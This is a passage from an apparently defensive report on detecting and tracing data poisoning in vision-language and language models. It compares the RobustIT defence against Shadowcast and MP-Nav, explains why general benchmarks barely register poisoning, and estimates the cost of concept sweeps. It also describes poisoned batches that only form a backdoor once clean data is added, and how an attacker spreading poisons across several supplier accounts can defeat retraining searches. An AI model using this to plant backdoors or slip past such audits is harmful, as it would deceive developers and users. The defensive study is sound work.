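| Attack | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, RobustIT | Clean test, undefended | Clean test, RobustIT | Clean test, no poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
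| Shadowcast | 97.2% | 7.7% | 90.2% | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| MP-Nav | 94.3% | 0.0% | 88.3% | 51.5% | 70.2% |

RobustIT cut Shadowcast's success rate by 89.5 points. The defended model's clean score was 13.7 points lower than the undefended model's, but still higher than that of a model trained without poisons. As with TraceGuard, the poisons had raised the undefended model's clean score, so the drop isn't good evidence that the defense harmed the model.

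With MP-Nav, by contrast, attack success fell by 94.33 points, to zero, but the clean score also fell by 36.83 points, ending almost 19 points below that of the model without poisons. Some of the protection may simply come from the model answering badly. In a more extreme case from the same study, RobustIT lowered attack success by 96.6 points against a trigger attack called VL-Trojan, but lowered the clean score by 92.4. Xun and colleagues had found that caption quality remained good against the same attack in their own tests.

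It is unclear why the method works on Shadowcast, since the attack has no trigger to disturb. Random cropping, a comparable disturbance, didn't stop the attack in Xu and colleagues' tests. Switching off half of the connector's channels may matter more, but no experiment has tested the two changes separately on this attack.

### Benchmarks barely move

A developer could train normally and then test the finished model. The usual tests are general benchmarks such as VizWiz, which consists of questions blind people asked about their own photographs, and GQA, which covers everyday scenes. Jian and Yang ran both on models trained with increasing amounts of poison. Two of their series appear below, for a model that learned to call red traffic lights green and a larger model that learned to call red cars blue.

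| Poison rate | Traffic light, Qwen3-VL-2B: VizWiz | Traffic light, Qwen3-VL-2B: GQA | Car, Qwen3-VL-8B: VizWiz | Car, Qwen3-VL-8B: GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.9% | 57.6% | 46.1% | 60.8% |
| 2% | 37.8% | 56.9% | 46.3% | 61.1% |
| 3% | 37.9% | 57.0% | 46.2% | 61.2% |
| 4% | 37.6% | 57.2% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| 5% | 37.6% | 57.3% | 46.1% | 61.1% |

At a 2% poison rate, the smaller model called 98% of red lights green but scored only 0.7 points below the clean model on GQA. That gap narrowed as the poison rate rose, so a lower GQA score is a poor sign of poisoning. At a 5% poison rate, the larger model called 86% of red cars blue and scored slightly higher on GQA than its clean version. Shadowcast had just as little effect on general benchmarks.

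A targeted attack should barely change a model's benchmark score. If 10 of 10,000 benchmark questions ask about the colour of a red traffic light, a model that gets all ten wrong loses a tenth of a percentage point. Ordinary training choices, such as the learning rate, can shift the score by more than this, and a developer usually has no copy of the model trained on clean data for comparison.

### Testing one concept, or ten thousand

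A test on the attacked concept works far better, but it is hard to know which concept to test. Suppose a developer shows the model ten ordinary photographs of Trump and raises an alarm if it gets at least five wrong. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time on each photograph would set off the alarm 99% of the time, assuming the answers are independent.

The developer could instead test a long list of concepts. With 10,000 concepts and ten photographs of each, the model would have to give 100,000 answers. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) reports measurements of an 8-billion-parameter text model that work out to about 0.4 seconds per answer of up to 128 tokens on one high-end processor. At that speed, the test would take about 11 hours, plus time to process the images.

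Open questions keep the number of answers manageable because "Who is this?" exposes a false name whichever name the attacker chose. Asking a yes/no question such as "Is this Biden?" for every possible confusion would mean testing about 100 million ordered pairs of concepts. But a single open question won't catch every attack. A model that has learned to call red cars blue will still correctly answer "a car" when asked what the picture shows. Asking ten questions per photograph, on colour, number, action and so on, would raise the computing time to about 107 hours.

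The photographs also need reliable labels. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 278 hours to check 100,000 photographs. Labeling is harder for poisons that teach an argument, because a question such as whether a meal is healthy may have no single correct answer.

False alarms may be the biggest drawback. Sun and colleagues studied a comparable problem in text-only models, using poisons that make a model insert a chosen word or sentence whenever it performs a particular task. Their auditor doesn't know the task or the inserted text, but has a list of 141 candidate tasks. For each one, the auditor generates 90 answers and looks for a string that appears in at least 60% of them but never appeared in the model's answers before fine-tuning.

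When run on all 141 tasks, this test flagged 21 of 30 clean models. It identified the correct task for only 16 of 108 poisoned models, partly because other tasks often scored higher. If false alarms were independent and equally likely on every task, flagging 70% of clean models would mean a false-alarm rate of about 0.85% per task. At that rate, testing 10,000 concepts would produce about 85 false alarms, each of which a developer would have to investigate.

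Sun and colleagues got much better results by shortening the list of tasks first. They gave the same text to the model before and after fine-tuning, measured how much its next-token probabilities had changed, and ran the full test only on the three tasks with the largest changes. This version identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 on which the attack had worked well. It flagged one of the 30 clean models and took about 1/31 of the computing time.

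A developer could try the same approach with images by measuring how much tuning changes the model's answers about a large collection of unlabelled photographs. A person would then check only the photographs whose answers changed most. Red traffic lights should rank high if tuning moved the answer from "red" to "green", but nobody has tested this on pixel poisons. Tuning on harmless data also changes answers, and in the text experiments the task that ranked first was usually one of two unrelated to the poison.

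A sweep cannot test a concept that is missing from its list. When Sun and colleagues removed the attacked task from the candidate list, their method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

### Why a batch can look harmless on its own

Developers who receive data from several suppliers might train a test model on each batch and accept the batch if the model behaves well. This test can miss poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data.

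In their main experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 examples contained numbers but no German words. A copy of the original model trained on these examples alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the prompts that didn't.

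Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned batch, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. Training favours the task, because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller adjustment. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve number lists, so the German never appears. Clean number lists rule out the task as the explanation and leave the name. The regression predicts that the share of the behaviour that appears when someone mentions the name is

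L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q × m))

where n is the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking German with the task and with the name. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%.

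The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The patch also made the classifier label other digits as 7, 9.8% of the time at first and 60.5% of the time after they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch.

A developer should therefore test a batch together with the data that will accompany it in training, because mixing it with generic data may not be enough. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared again, so a test on that mixture would also have passed the batch.

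This doesn't mean that clean data generally strengthens poisons. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean data surrounded them. Clarke and colleagues studied two small language models and a digit classifier, using datasets they built for the purpose, but no vision-language models. In the German experiment, the effect also needed a trigger, and removing the names eliminated it in all nine settings they tried, so the finding is more relevant to a backdoor such as CBV than to Shadowcast, which has no trigger.

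### Records of who supplied each image

If a test exposes a false answer, the developer needs to find out where it came from. This is much easier with provenance records, which list who supplied each image and caption, when they arrived and any changes made since. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that companies add data generated midway through training only after tracking and vetting its origin.

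A record can include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the image file that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The hash would reveal that someone had swapped the picture at a web address after the developer approved it, but not that the file was already poisoned when the developer computed the hash.

Records also let the developer locate a fault by retraining. The developer leaves out one supplier's data at a time, retrains the model, and repeats the question it got wrong. With 20 suppliers, this takes 20 training runs. If only one supplier is responsible, the developer can instead leave out half the suppliers at a time and narrow the search to the half whose removal fixes the answer, which takes about five runs. For a model such as MiniGPT-4, whose second stage of tuning took seven minutes, even 20 runs would take less than two and a half hours.

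If a single supplier is responsible, removing its data should make an obvious difference. When Li and colleagues removed all the Shadowcast poisons, the attack stopped working. A small drop in the attack's success is weaker evidence, because deleting clean examples at random was enough to weaken MP-Nav. A developer should therefore repeat the training before blaming the supplier.

The clean-test score can be misleading, because removing the poisons may lower it, as happened with Shadowcast. A developer who looked only at that score might decide that the supplier's data was valuable and put it back.

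An attacker who controls several accounts can also defeat the search. Suppose four suppliers each contribute 25 of the 100 poisons. Leaving out one supplier leaves 75, and in Xu and colleagues' tests, Shadowcast succeeded more than 80% of the time with more than 50 poisons. Leaving out two leaves 50, and the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time with only 30. The developer could instead start with trusted data of the same kind and add one supplier at a time. Each would add 25 poisons, not far below 30, so the false answer should appear often enough to notice.

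Even a clear result shows only how the poison reached the developer. A supplier who collects photographs from the web may have unknowingly passed on an altered image, so the developer may need that supplier's records to trace the image further.
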